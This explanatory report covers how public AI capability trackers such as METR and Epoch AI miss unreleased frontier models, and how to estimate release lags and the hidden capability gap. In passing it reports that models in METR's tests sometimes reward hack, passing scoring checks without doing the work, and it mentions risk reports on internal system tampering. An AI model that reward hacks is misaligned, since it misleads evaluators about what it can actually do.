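# Correcting public AI capability trends for unreleased frontier models

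## What public capability trackers measure and which models they leave out

An AI capability tracker is an outside organisation's regularly updated measurement of how capable AI models are. The organisation gives new models a common set of tests and plots the results by date, showing how good the best model is and how quickly the best result has been rising. Much of the public discussion relies on two trackers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks (standardised tests with a fixed way of marking) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

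Forecasters rely heavily on these numbers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a typical use. In January 2026, Cotra started from the longest task length METR had measured, about five hours, extrapolated the past growth rate with some allowance for a recent speed-up, and made a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours.

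Forecasts based on public capability charts miss most models that outsiders cannot use, because the charts omit them. Developers train, test and work with their models before selling them, so there are two frontiers to distinguish. The public frontier is the best capability score among models that outsiders can use or that a tracker has published scores for. The true frontier is the best capability of any model that exists on a given date, released or not.

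The public frontier can understate the true frontier's level, its growth, or both. If every developer always keeps a new model in-house for three months, the public chart runs three months late, so its level is too low but its slope is right. If the wait instead grows from three months to nine over a year, the public sees only six months' worth of progress that year, and the chart shows half the true speed. A shrinking wait makes progress look faster than it is.

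### How METR gets a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with clear criteria that a program can check. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.

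METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps during a test, and adjusts the pair on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the model six separate times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which the model passed the scoring program's checks without doing the work, and correct the scores.

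The result is a long list of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success p for a task of human length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

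On this curve, a hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 23% chance on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, would be 48 minutes, about a fifth of its four-hour horizon. METR found a similar drop for real models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure.

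Time horizons are easy to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer in the first days of a contract, who takes longer than someone who knows the project.

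The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In a reanalysis from late 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a doubling is not quite a fixed unit of progress.

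The human times are a weak point too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The time in which the frontier horizon doubles changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. On this evidence, the chart's growth rate is more reliable than any single point on it. However, the check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time.

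### How Epoch puts different benchmarks on one scale

METR's method requires enough access to run every model on the same test suite. Epoch AI mostly uses scores that already exist. Of the 59 benchmarks it draws on, it runs 13 itself, takes 32 from other groups' leaderboards and uses developers' own figures for 14. Most models have results on only a fraction of these benchmarks, and a score of 60% on an easy benchmark may reflect less ability than 20% on a hard one.

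Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with both problems. It treats each score as the meeting of a model's ability with a test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores. Epoch uses a computer to find the values of C, D and a that together best fit all the observed scores.

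Models that took different sets of tests can be compared if those sets overlap. Suppose one model has taken an easy exam and a medium one, while another has taken the medium exam and a hard one. Their results on the medium exam show which model is stronger, and from that we can work out how much harder or easier the other two exams are. With enough such links, even two models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale.

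The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the only two scores in its data without an error range. Ten points is therefore half the gap between those two models' scores, but a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

Before the fit, Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing earns zero, and corrects for tests with a known share of faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of about 40%, so without the correction even a perfect model would have scored far below full marks. If a model has results from several settings on one benchmark, Epoch keeps the highest. METR's time horizons are among the 59 inputs, so agreement between the two trackers is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

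### Where the trends stand

METR's March 2025 paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and re-measured many of the models, carrying over the earlier figures for the oldest ones. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days (METR, 2026).

Recent growth is much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is METR's latest update on public models. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that the frontier horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it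 doubles every seven months.

The update also widened what METR tests. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports from an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now come out "borderline above the bar", against "clearly below" a year earlier. (The same article gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. The 2025 paper's figure for 2019 to 2025 was seven.)

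The ECI shows a similar pattern in different units. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models released before and alongside them.

Epoch's data for that line stop at 1 September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the new leaders, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Extending the September line gave about 168 for that week, and the 90% range for the next record-setting model reached about 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of that range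 and about five months ahead of the line. The jump is dated to the model's public release, which came after Anthropic already had the model.

A separate dispute is whether such scores carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts ECI scores into time horizons and compares them with what OpenAI and Google have published about real tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR agrees at least on the direction of the gap. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and has found that models do worse on messier ones. Correcting for unreleased models therefore gives a better estimate of test performance, but possibly a poor one of usefulness.

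### Which models are missing

METR's chart covers public models. Its policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, because the test infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check the runs. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

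METR logs when it added each model. Comparing those dates with the release dates in Epoch AI's data gives a rough idea of how long after release METR adds a model.

| Model | Release | Added to METR's chart | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
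| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

METR's evaluation process takes a week or more, but its results for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared within a day of release, so it must have started testing them earlier. METR therefore sometimes knows the time horizon of a model that the public cannot yet use, and withholds the number until launch. For a separate risk report, it also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The public chart includes at least one model that was not generally available, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which at first only chosen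 partners could use.

The long waits do limited damage because METR plots each model at its release date, so a late result fills in a past gap without changing the shape of the curve. But until that result arrives, the most recent part of the chart can be too low. In mid-January 2026, for example, the chart had no point for Gemini 3 Pro, which had set an ECI record two months earlier.

Skipped models are a bigger problem. After its May 2026 update, METR's page listed three recent models without a time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's stronger variant, GPT-5.5 Pro, held the ECI record in Epoch's data from 23 April until 9 June. So METR's coverage has gaps at the top of the public frontier, even without counting models that are still in-house.

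The ECI has a different inclusion rule. Epoch AI currently reports scores for 264 models and excludes any model with fewer than four benchmark results because the estimate would be too uncertain. That requirement is easy for a public model to meet but nearly impossible for an unreleased one, because leaderboard operators don't have access to it. Epoch accepts developers' figures for 14 benchmarks, but these are mostly old ones, such as MMLU and GSM8K, on which recent models have little room to improve. Claude Mythos Preview appears on METR's chart but not in the data behind Epoch's September trend. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports faster recent progress on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, but AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

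No new model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September 2026. Because the index leaves out unreleased models, readers cannot tell from it alone whether the companies' internal models also stopped improving during those twelve weeks.

Estimates of how far one group of developers trails another also leave out unreleased models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed in March. That suggests a lag of a little over four months, though the error ranges overlap. But both companies had their models for some time before releasing them, and the estimate is right only if they held them back equally long. The same problem affects comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. If closed developers keep their best models in-house for longer, the true gap is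 wider than the published one.

### When the test runs out

A tracker can also miss progress in a public model that it has tested. When a model solves nearly every task in METR's suite, too few failures remain to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. To address this, METR expanded the suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within months this was still too few, and since May 2026 METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

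Cotra, who works at METR, shows that estimates had become very imprecise even below that line. The estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the current pace. Any unreleased model that METR tested on the same suite would have hit the same ceiling, so the suite could give only a lower bound for the strongest models.

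The longer tasks in the November update allow it to measure longer time horizons. However, long tasks are more likely than short ones to have an estimated human completion time instead of a measured one, because few people will spend a week on a benchmark task, and errors in those estimates directly affect the horizon. The ECI is less limited by a ceiling because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models saturate the old ones, but at any moment the leading model's score depends on the few tests it has not yet mastered.

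### What to check in any tracker

- Which models does it cover? Look for the word "public", for a minimum number of results, and for a list of omissions. If a developer's strongest known model is absent, the top score is a lower bound.
- Which date is on the horizontal axis? METR and Epoch both use the release date. To place a model on the true frontier one needs the date when its developer first had it, and that is earlier by an amount that differs from model to model.
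- How long does a model wait between release and its first score? With waits like those in the table above, the most recent two or three months of a chart are provisional, and a flat stretch there is weak evidence of a slowdown.
- Where is the ceiling? Count the tasks that the best model still fails, and look at the width of its error range. If the upper end is several times the central estimate, the tracker can no longer rank the strongest models, released or not.

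## Estimating how long models stay inside the company

A model's release lag is the time from its first substantial internal use to its general release. Developers rarely publish the date of first internal use, so any estimate is based on a few models for which someone disclosed it, plus some that outsiders have heard of but cannot use.

### The stages of delay

Six dates matter in the life of a frontier model:

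- Training ends. This can mean two different dates, because pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) may finish months before the later training that makes the model useful.
- Internal use begins. Staff start doing real work with the model, and the release lag runs from here.
- Outsiders test the model before its release.
- Limited release gives chosen partners access.
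- General release opens the model to ordinary customers. The release lag ends here.
- A tracker publishes a score. For the nine models compared earlier, METR took between zero and 77 days after release.

A company can skip stages or change their order. It may give staff an early version of a model while it is still training the final one.

Using terms loosely causes mistakes when collecting these dates. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes calling a model "internally deployed" if it does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. "Unreleased" would cover only models that no one, or almost no one, outside the developer can use. Under these definitions, a company's remark that its engineers rely on a model does not show that the model is unreleased.

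The length of the testing stage is hard to estimate. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published durations and warns that they may not be typical, because many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. A test date still proves that the model existed by then.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has an unusually complete public record.

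| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | 0 |
| March | METR tests an early version | 5 to 35 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, for partners only | 42 |
| 8 May | METR adds the early version to its chart | 73 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public | 105 |

The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes the model's tests and risks. Signs of strong capabilities during training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. So the model was already running in some form before 24 February.

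METR had access to Claude Mythos for a limited period in March. It estimated that the model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The best public model on METR's chart at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

In April Anthropic decided against making the model generally available because it could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, Anthropic offered access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that some partners had been using the model before the announcement. The limited release therefore began on an earlier, unpublished date.

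METR's chart entry of 8 May is labelled "early". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training) from a much stronger April version, which the partners received. The point was therefore added to the public chart about two months after the test, and it represents a weaker model than the one the partners already had.

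Mythos Preview never had a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same underlying weights (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that send risky cybersecurity and biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore got a model at least as good as Mythos Preview for most work 105 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, but still had no equivalent for cybersecurity.

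A growth estimate needs to date both models from the same stage, such as first internal use or public release, and these dates are easy to mix up. In a comment on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader counted 61 days from the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February to the system card of 7 April. With an estimated 5.7-fold jump in time horizon, that gave a doubling time of about 24 days. Counting only to Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview would give 19 days and a doubling time of about eight. Neither figure measures growth at the true frontier, because both counts start at the public release of Opus 4.6, which had already spent an unknown period inside Anthropic.

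### Older cases

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders describe two models that OpenAI held for months before release. The company finished pretraining GPT-4 in roughly August 2022, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It also kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Their evidence is that the work existed by November 2023, under the earlier name "Q*", and o1 came out in September 2024.

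Neither wait exactly fits the definition of release lag. A model may not see substantial use until some time after pretraining ends, so seven months may be too long for GPT-4. Q* may have been closer to a research demonstration than to a model that staff could work with.

The record for o3 errs in the opposite direction. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024, with benchmark scores that were later disputed, and released it on 16 April 2025. Even after the release, we know only a minimum for how long o3 stayed inside the company, because OpenAI must have had it before the announcement. That minimum is 117 days, or 3.8 months.

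Competition is a reason to expect shorter waits before release since GPT-4. Buck and Anders argue that OpenAI could no longer risk holding back a leading model for seven months, and Epoch AI's data fit this. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release, but as of July 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months. If a company held a model back for seven months, a rival would probably overtake it in the meantime.

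### Models that have not come out

In July 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, wrote on 28 August that the model would not be released for months, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. A new flagship release therefore does not show that the developer has released its best work in every field.

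Several more unreleased models became known through mathematical results in 2026. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Retraction Watch, on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026, Axios) reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, made with an unreleased research version of Claude. These results show that a model existed by a certain date, but not how capable it is outside mathematics. They also appear some time after the model exists, since someone had to run it and check the proof before publishing.

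Anthropic disclosed another hidden model in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers two successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. The stronger one, Model 2, was already in heavy use inside the company, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Model 2 must have existed by 15 July, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to the models under assessment as the "July 15th models". That review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

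Anthropic said it had no current plan to release Model 2. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the company had said much the same about Mythos in April, two months before Fable 5. When a developer says it has no plan to release a model, it probably won't release it that week, but this is only weak evidence about whether it will do so in the following year.

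The table lists the cases. For a model without a general release, it gives the last date on which a source describes it as unreleased, and then the wait up to 5 December 2026, assuming it was still unreleased on that date.

| Model | First dated sign | General release, or last report of it as unreleased | Wait, in months | Wait if still unreleased on 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
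| GPT-4 | about August 2022 | released March 2023 | 7 | – | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | November 2023 | released September 2024 | 10 | – | Buck and Anders |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | released 16 April 2025 | 3.8 | – | OpenAI; METR |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | unreleased 28 August 2025 | at least 1.3 | 16.6 | Delaney and Acharya |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | partners only; successor 9 June 2026 | at least 3.4 | 9.3 | Anthropic |
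| OpenAI's unit distance model | May 2026 | unreleased May 2026 | at least 0 | at least 6.2 | The Decoder |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | by 15 July 2026 | unreleased mid-August 2026 | at least 1 | 4.7 | SC Media |
| OpenAI's October mathematics model | 6 October 2026 | unreleased 24 November 2026 | at least 1.6 | 2 | Mills |
| Claude research version | November 2026 | unreleased 24 November 2026 | at least 0 | at least 0.4 | Mills |

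If OpenAI's May and October models are the same one, they should share a row with a confirmed wait of almost six months.

### Why a plain average comes out too short

The three models with a release in the table stayed inside the company for 6.9 months on average, with a median of seven. Leaving out the other six biases the average downward, because models that are released quickly are counted first. Suppose ten models enter internal use in January, and five are released after three months and five after twelve. An analyst who averages the completed releases in June gets three months, while the true average is seven and a half.

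Statisticians call a model that is still inside a censored observation: its wait so far sets a minimum for its release lag. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, makes use of these minimums. At each release, the analyst counts the models that had waited at least that long (n) and the number that came out at that point (d). The share of models still inside after t months is then

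S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each release time up to t. A censored model counts towards n for as long as its known wait lasts. After that it drops out of the count, without counting as a release.

Here is the calculation if all six hidden models were still unreleased on 5 December 2026:

| Months inside | Models that had waited that long (n) | Releases (d) | Share still inside afterwards |
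|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (o3) | 7 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 7 (GPT-4) | 4 | 1 | 86% × 3/4 = 64% |
| 10 (o1) | 2 | 1 | 64% × 1/2 = 32% |

At 3.8 months the count is seven rather than nine, because the two most recent mathematics models have been inside the company for less time than that. Model 2 and the unit distance model drop out of the count before seven months, and Mythos Preview drops out before ten. The share of models still inside the company first falls below half at ten months, so the median lag is ten months instead of seven.

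That correction depends entirely on the assumption about 5 December. If we count only the waits that a source confirms, the longest censored one is Mythos Preview's 3.4 months, which is shorter than the quickest completed release. All six hidden models then drop out before the first step of the calculation, and the median stays at seven months. OpenAI may well have built its olympiad model into a later product under another name. A yearly statement from each developer on which of its known models remain unreleased would improve this estimate more than any statistical refinement.

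Three releases are also a very small sample, and the usual error formula for this method gives a 95% range of about 23% to 100% for the share of models still inside the company after seven months. The sample is not random either. A model that stays inside for a year is more likely to be reported on before its release than one that stays for six weeks, and the sample leaves out ordinary releases, for which nobody disclosed a starting date. Both effects make the typical wait look longer than it is. Starting dates that are recorded too late, as with o3, make it look shorter.

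The method also assumes that a censored model is as likely to be released as any other model that has waited equally long. This assumption fails for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic has replaced it and has little reason to release it now. Some models never come out. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that a provider may use a model only internally for its whole lifetime. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train large base models, keep them, and sell cheaper models distilled from them, which are smaller models trained to imitate the larger ones. If some models never come out, the average lag is infinite, but the median is still finite as long as more than half are released.

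### Timing the capability instead of the model

Forecasters usually care more about when the public can use an equally good model than about when a particular model comes out. Measuring the wait until that point solves the problem of replaced models. By this measure, Mythos Preview's wait lasted 3.4 months and ended with Fable 5, excluding cybersecurity and biology.

Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's AECI. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 11.5 points above Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. The two indexes are not directly comparable, but the difference is so large that Fable 5.2 very likely passed Model 2. If so, the wait was at most 3.8 months from 15 July, plus however long Anthropic had Model 2 before then.

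By this measure, the wait for OpenAI's olympiad model is shorter than 16.6 months, because public models have become much better at mathematics since July 2025. The ten-month median therefore greatly overstates how far behind the public is. Anthropic's two cases from 2026 suggest a delay of about three and a half to four months, but they cover only one company and don't include the models that caused alarm in the autumn.

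### Testimony about today's gap

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some staff want to keep future frontier models internal permanently. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. Neither company disputes that stronger models exist in the replies Mills quotes.

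The number of sources at two companies makes it hard to doubt that there was a real gap in November 2026, but their accounts don't establish its size. "Far more powerful" is not a measurement and could describe a model that is months ahead in mathematics and hacking but only slightly better at office work. People who are worried about a model are also more likely to speak to a reporter. The report is better evidence that delays before release are getting longer, because the reasons it gives (unsolved control problems and stricter release rules) also apply to the next models.

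Delaney and Acharya, who study AI policy, wrote in 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before release. They expected this delay to grow, since a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner as a secret. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Others cited the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about results as pressures against secrecy. These forecasts are about incentives and don't measure the delay in any particular month.

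People online often estimate that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones, but nobody seems to have derived that number from data. One objection is that OpenAI's programmers would have little use for the public version of Claude Code, a rival's product, if they had coding models that far ahead. This objection was somewhat persuasive for coding, at least when people made it. It does not apply to a specialised mathematics model, which might not help with ordinary programming.

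Buck and Anders offer the most careful low estimate. They judge that a job at a frontier company is as useful as a crystal ball that shows an outsider the future 2.5 months ahead. The median view among company staff they asked was similar. But this figure can't be used as a release lag, because it measures how useful all inside information, including how companies train and align their models, would be for making AI safer to an outsider who already hears a good deal of gossip. They thought staff learned about capabilities only a little sooner than outsiders, because companies now release most models soon after finishing and testing them. They treated Mythos Preview as only a partial exception, since Anthropic published its test results about a month after internal use began. That is fair for someone who wants to know what exists, but a tracker that needs to run its own tests still can't do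 so.

METR made a more direct comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined four leading developers' best internal models between 16 February and 16 March. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. If so, public documentation had caught up within about nine weeks of the end of the assessment. However, a model can be documented without being released. Mythos Preview had a long system card by then, but ordinary customers could not use it. The finding is therefore better evidence of how much capability was secret in the spring than of how much was unavailable to customers.

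Model 2 is also evidence against a large gap. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. Zvi estimates that its 1.5-point lead represents about a month of progress, but suspects this is too low because Anthropic may not have polished the general skills of a model meant for internal work.

It is also hard to say which internal model is "best". A checkpoint may excel at proofs but be unpleasant to use for anything else, or cost so much to run that even the developer's staff limit their use of it. A strict definition of the frontier still includes such a checkpoint, since the capability exists. But an unfinished or very expensive model should count for less when predicting what companies can do with their own models from day to day.

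Much of the disagreement comes from timing. The testimony for a small gap dates mostly from before the autumn of 2026, while Mills's sources spoke in November, after the mathematics results. Both accounts can be right if the gap widened in between, as Buck and Anders predicted it would once a company felt safely ahead and AI was speeding up its research.

For December 2026, three to six months is a reasonable range for the delay. The lower end is based on how long the public waited for models equal to Mythos Preview and Model 2. The upper end is a judgement that allows for the reports this autumn of safety problems delaying releases. Longer delays are quite possible in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has withheld its strongest capabilities from the public since April.

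## Converting a delay into a capability gap

To turn a delay into a capability gap, a forecaster needs to know how fast the true frontier is moving. A four-month delay matters much more now that METR's time horizon, which used to double every seven months, doubles almost twice as fast.

### From months to a multiple

Suppose the time horizon of the best existing model doubles every d months. If it starts at H₀, then after t months it is

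H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose also that the public gets each level of capability L months after the developer does. The best public horizon today is then the best internal horizon of L months ago, H(t − L). Dividing one by the other gives the shortfall:

H(t) / H(t − L) = 2^(L/d)

H₀ and t cancel, so the factor is the same whether the current horizon is an hour or a month. With the doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, a two-month delay makes the public figure too low by a factor of about 1.5. The factor is about 2.2 for four months and 3.2 for six. If the best public model can finish tasks that take about a working week, as Faisal reports of GPT-6 Astra, a four-month delay implies an internal model that can finish tasks that take a little over two.

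The ECI rises linearly, so the gap in points is the yearly rate times L/12, where L is the delay in months. At 14 points a year, the gap is about 4.7 points for a four-month delay and 7 points for a six-month delay. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.6 points more than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

In these formulas, L is the wait until an equally good model is publicly available, roughly three to six months in late 2026, not the time a particular model spends in-house.

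The starting point needs care too. The formulas compare the two frontiers on the same day, so the correction belongs on top of a trend line read at today's date. Anyone who starts from the last point on the chart must add that point's age to the delay. On 1 September 2026, the leading model in Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5, had been out for 84 days, or 2.8 months. With a four-month delay, the estimate for the true frontier on that day is 162.5 + 14 × 6.8/12, or about 170. Epoch's fitted line stood at about 165 by then, and adding 4.7 points to it gives the same answer. (Fable 5.2 scored 174 ten weeks later. If Anthropic already had it on 1 September, 170 was too low.)

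Choosing the doubling time is harder. Strictly, d should describe the true frontier over the last L months, which nobody outside the companies can measure. The usual substitute is the public doubling time, which depends on the period. METR's figures from January 2026 gave 196 days for the whole record from 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023. After METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the figure since 2023 became about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For a four-month delay, the long-run figure gives a factor of 1.5, the figure since 2023 gives 1.9, and the latest one gives 2.2.

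Correcting for a delay is a short forecast, since it extends the public trend L months beyond the models that outsiders have seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested such forecasts by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checking how well they predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. That supports extending the recent line by a few months. However, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and they would give a larger gap.

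The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML is a set of programming tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. A factor of 2.2 therefore applies to tests of that kind. For other skills, d may be longer and the gap smaller.

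### When the growth rate is wrong too

Let C(t) be the true frontier on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, such as ECI points or the number of doublings. The public frontier is then C(t − L), where L itself may change over time. Differentiating gives the slope that outsiders measure:

measured slope = true slope L months ago × (1 − dL/dt)

The term dL/dt is the number of months the delay grows per calendar month. If the delay is constant, dL/dt is zero, and if progress is also steady, the chart shows the right speed but is late. The table shows how steady progress appears on the chart if the delay changes at a constant rate over a year.

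| Delay over the year | 1 − dL/dt | Progress visible in 12 months | A true doubling time of 3.6 months looks like | A true 14 ECI points a year look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 4 months | 1 | 12 months' worth | 3.6 months | 14 |
| grows from 2 to 6 months | 2/3 | 8 months' worth | 5.4 months | 9.3 |
| shrinks from 6 to 2 months | 4/3 | 16 months' worth | 2.7 months | 18.7 |

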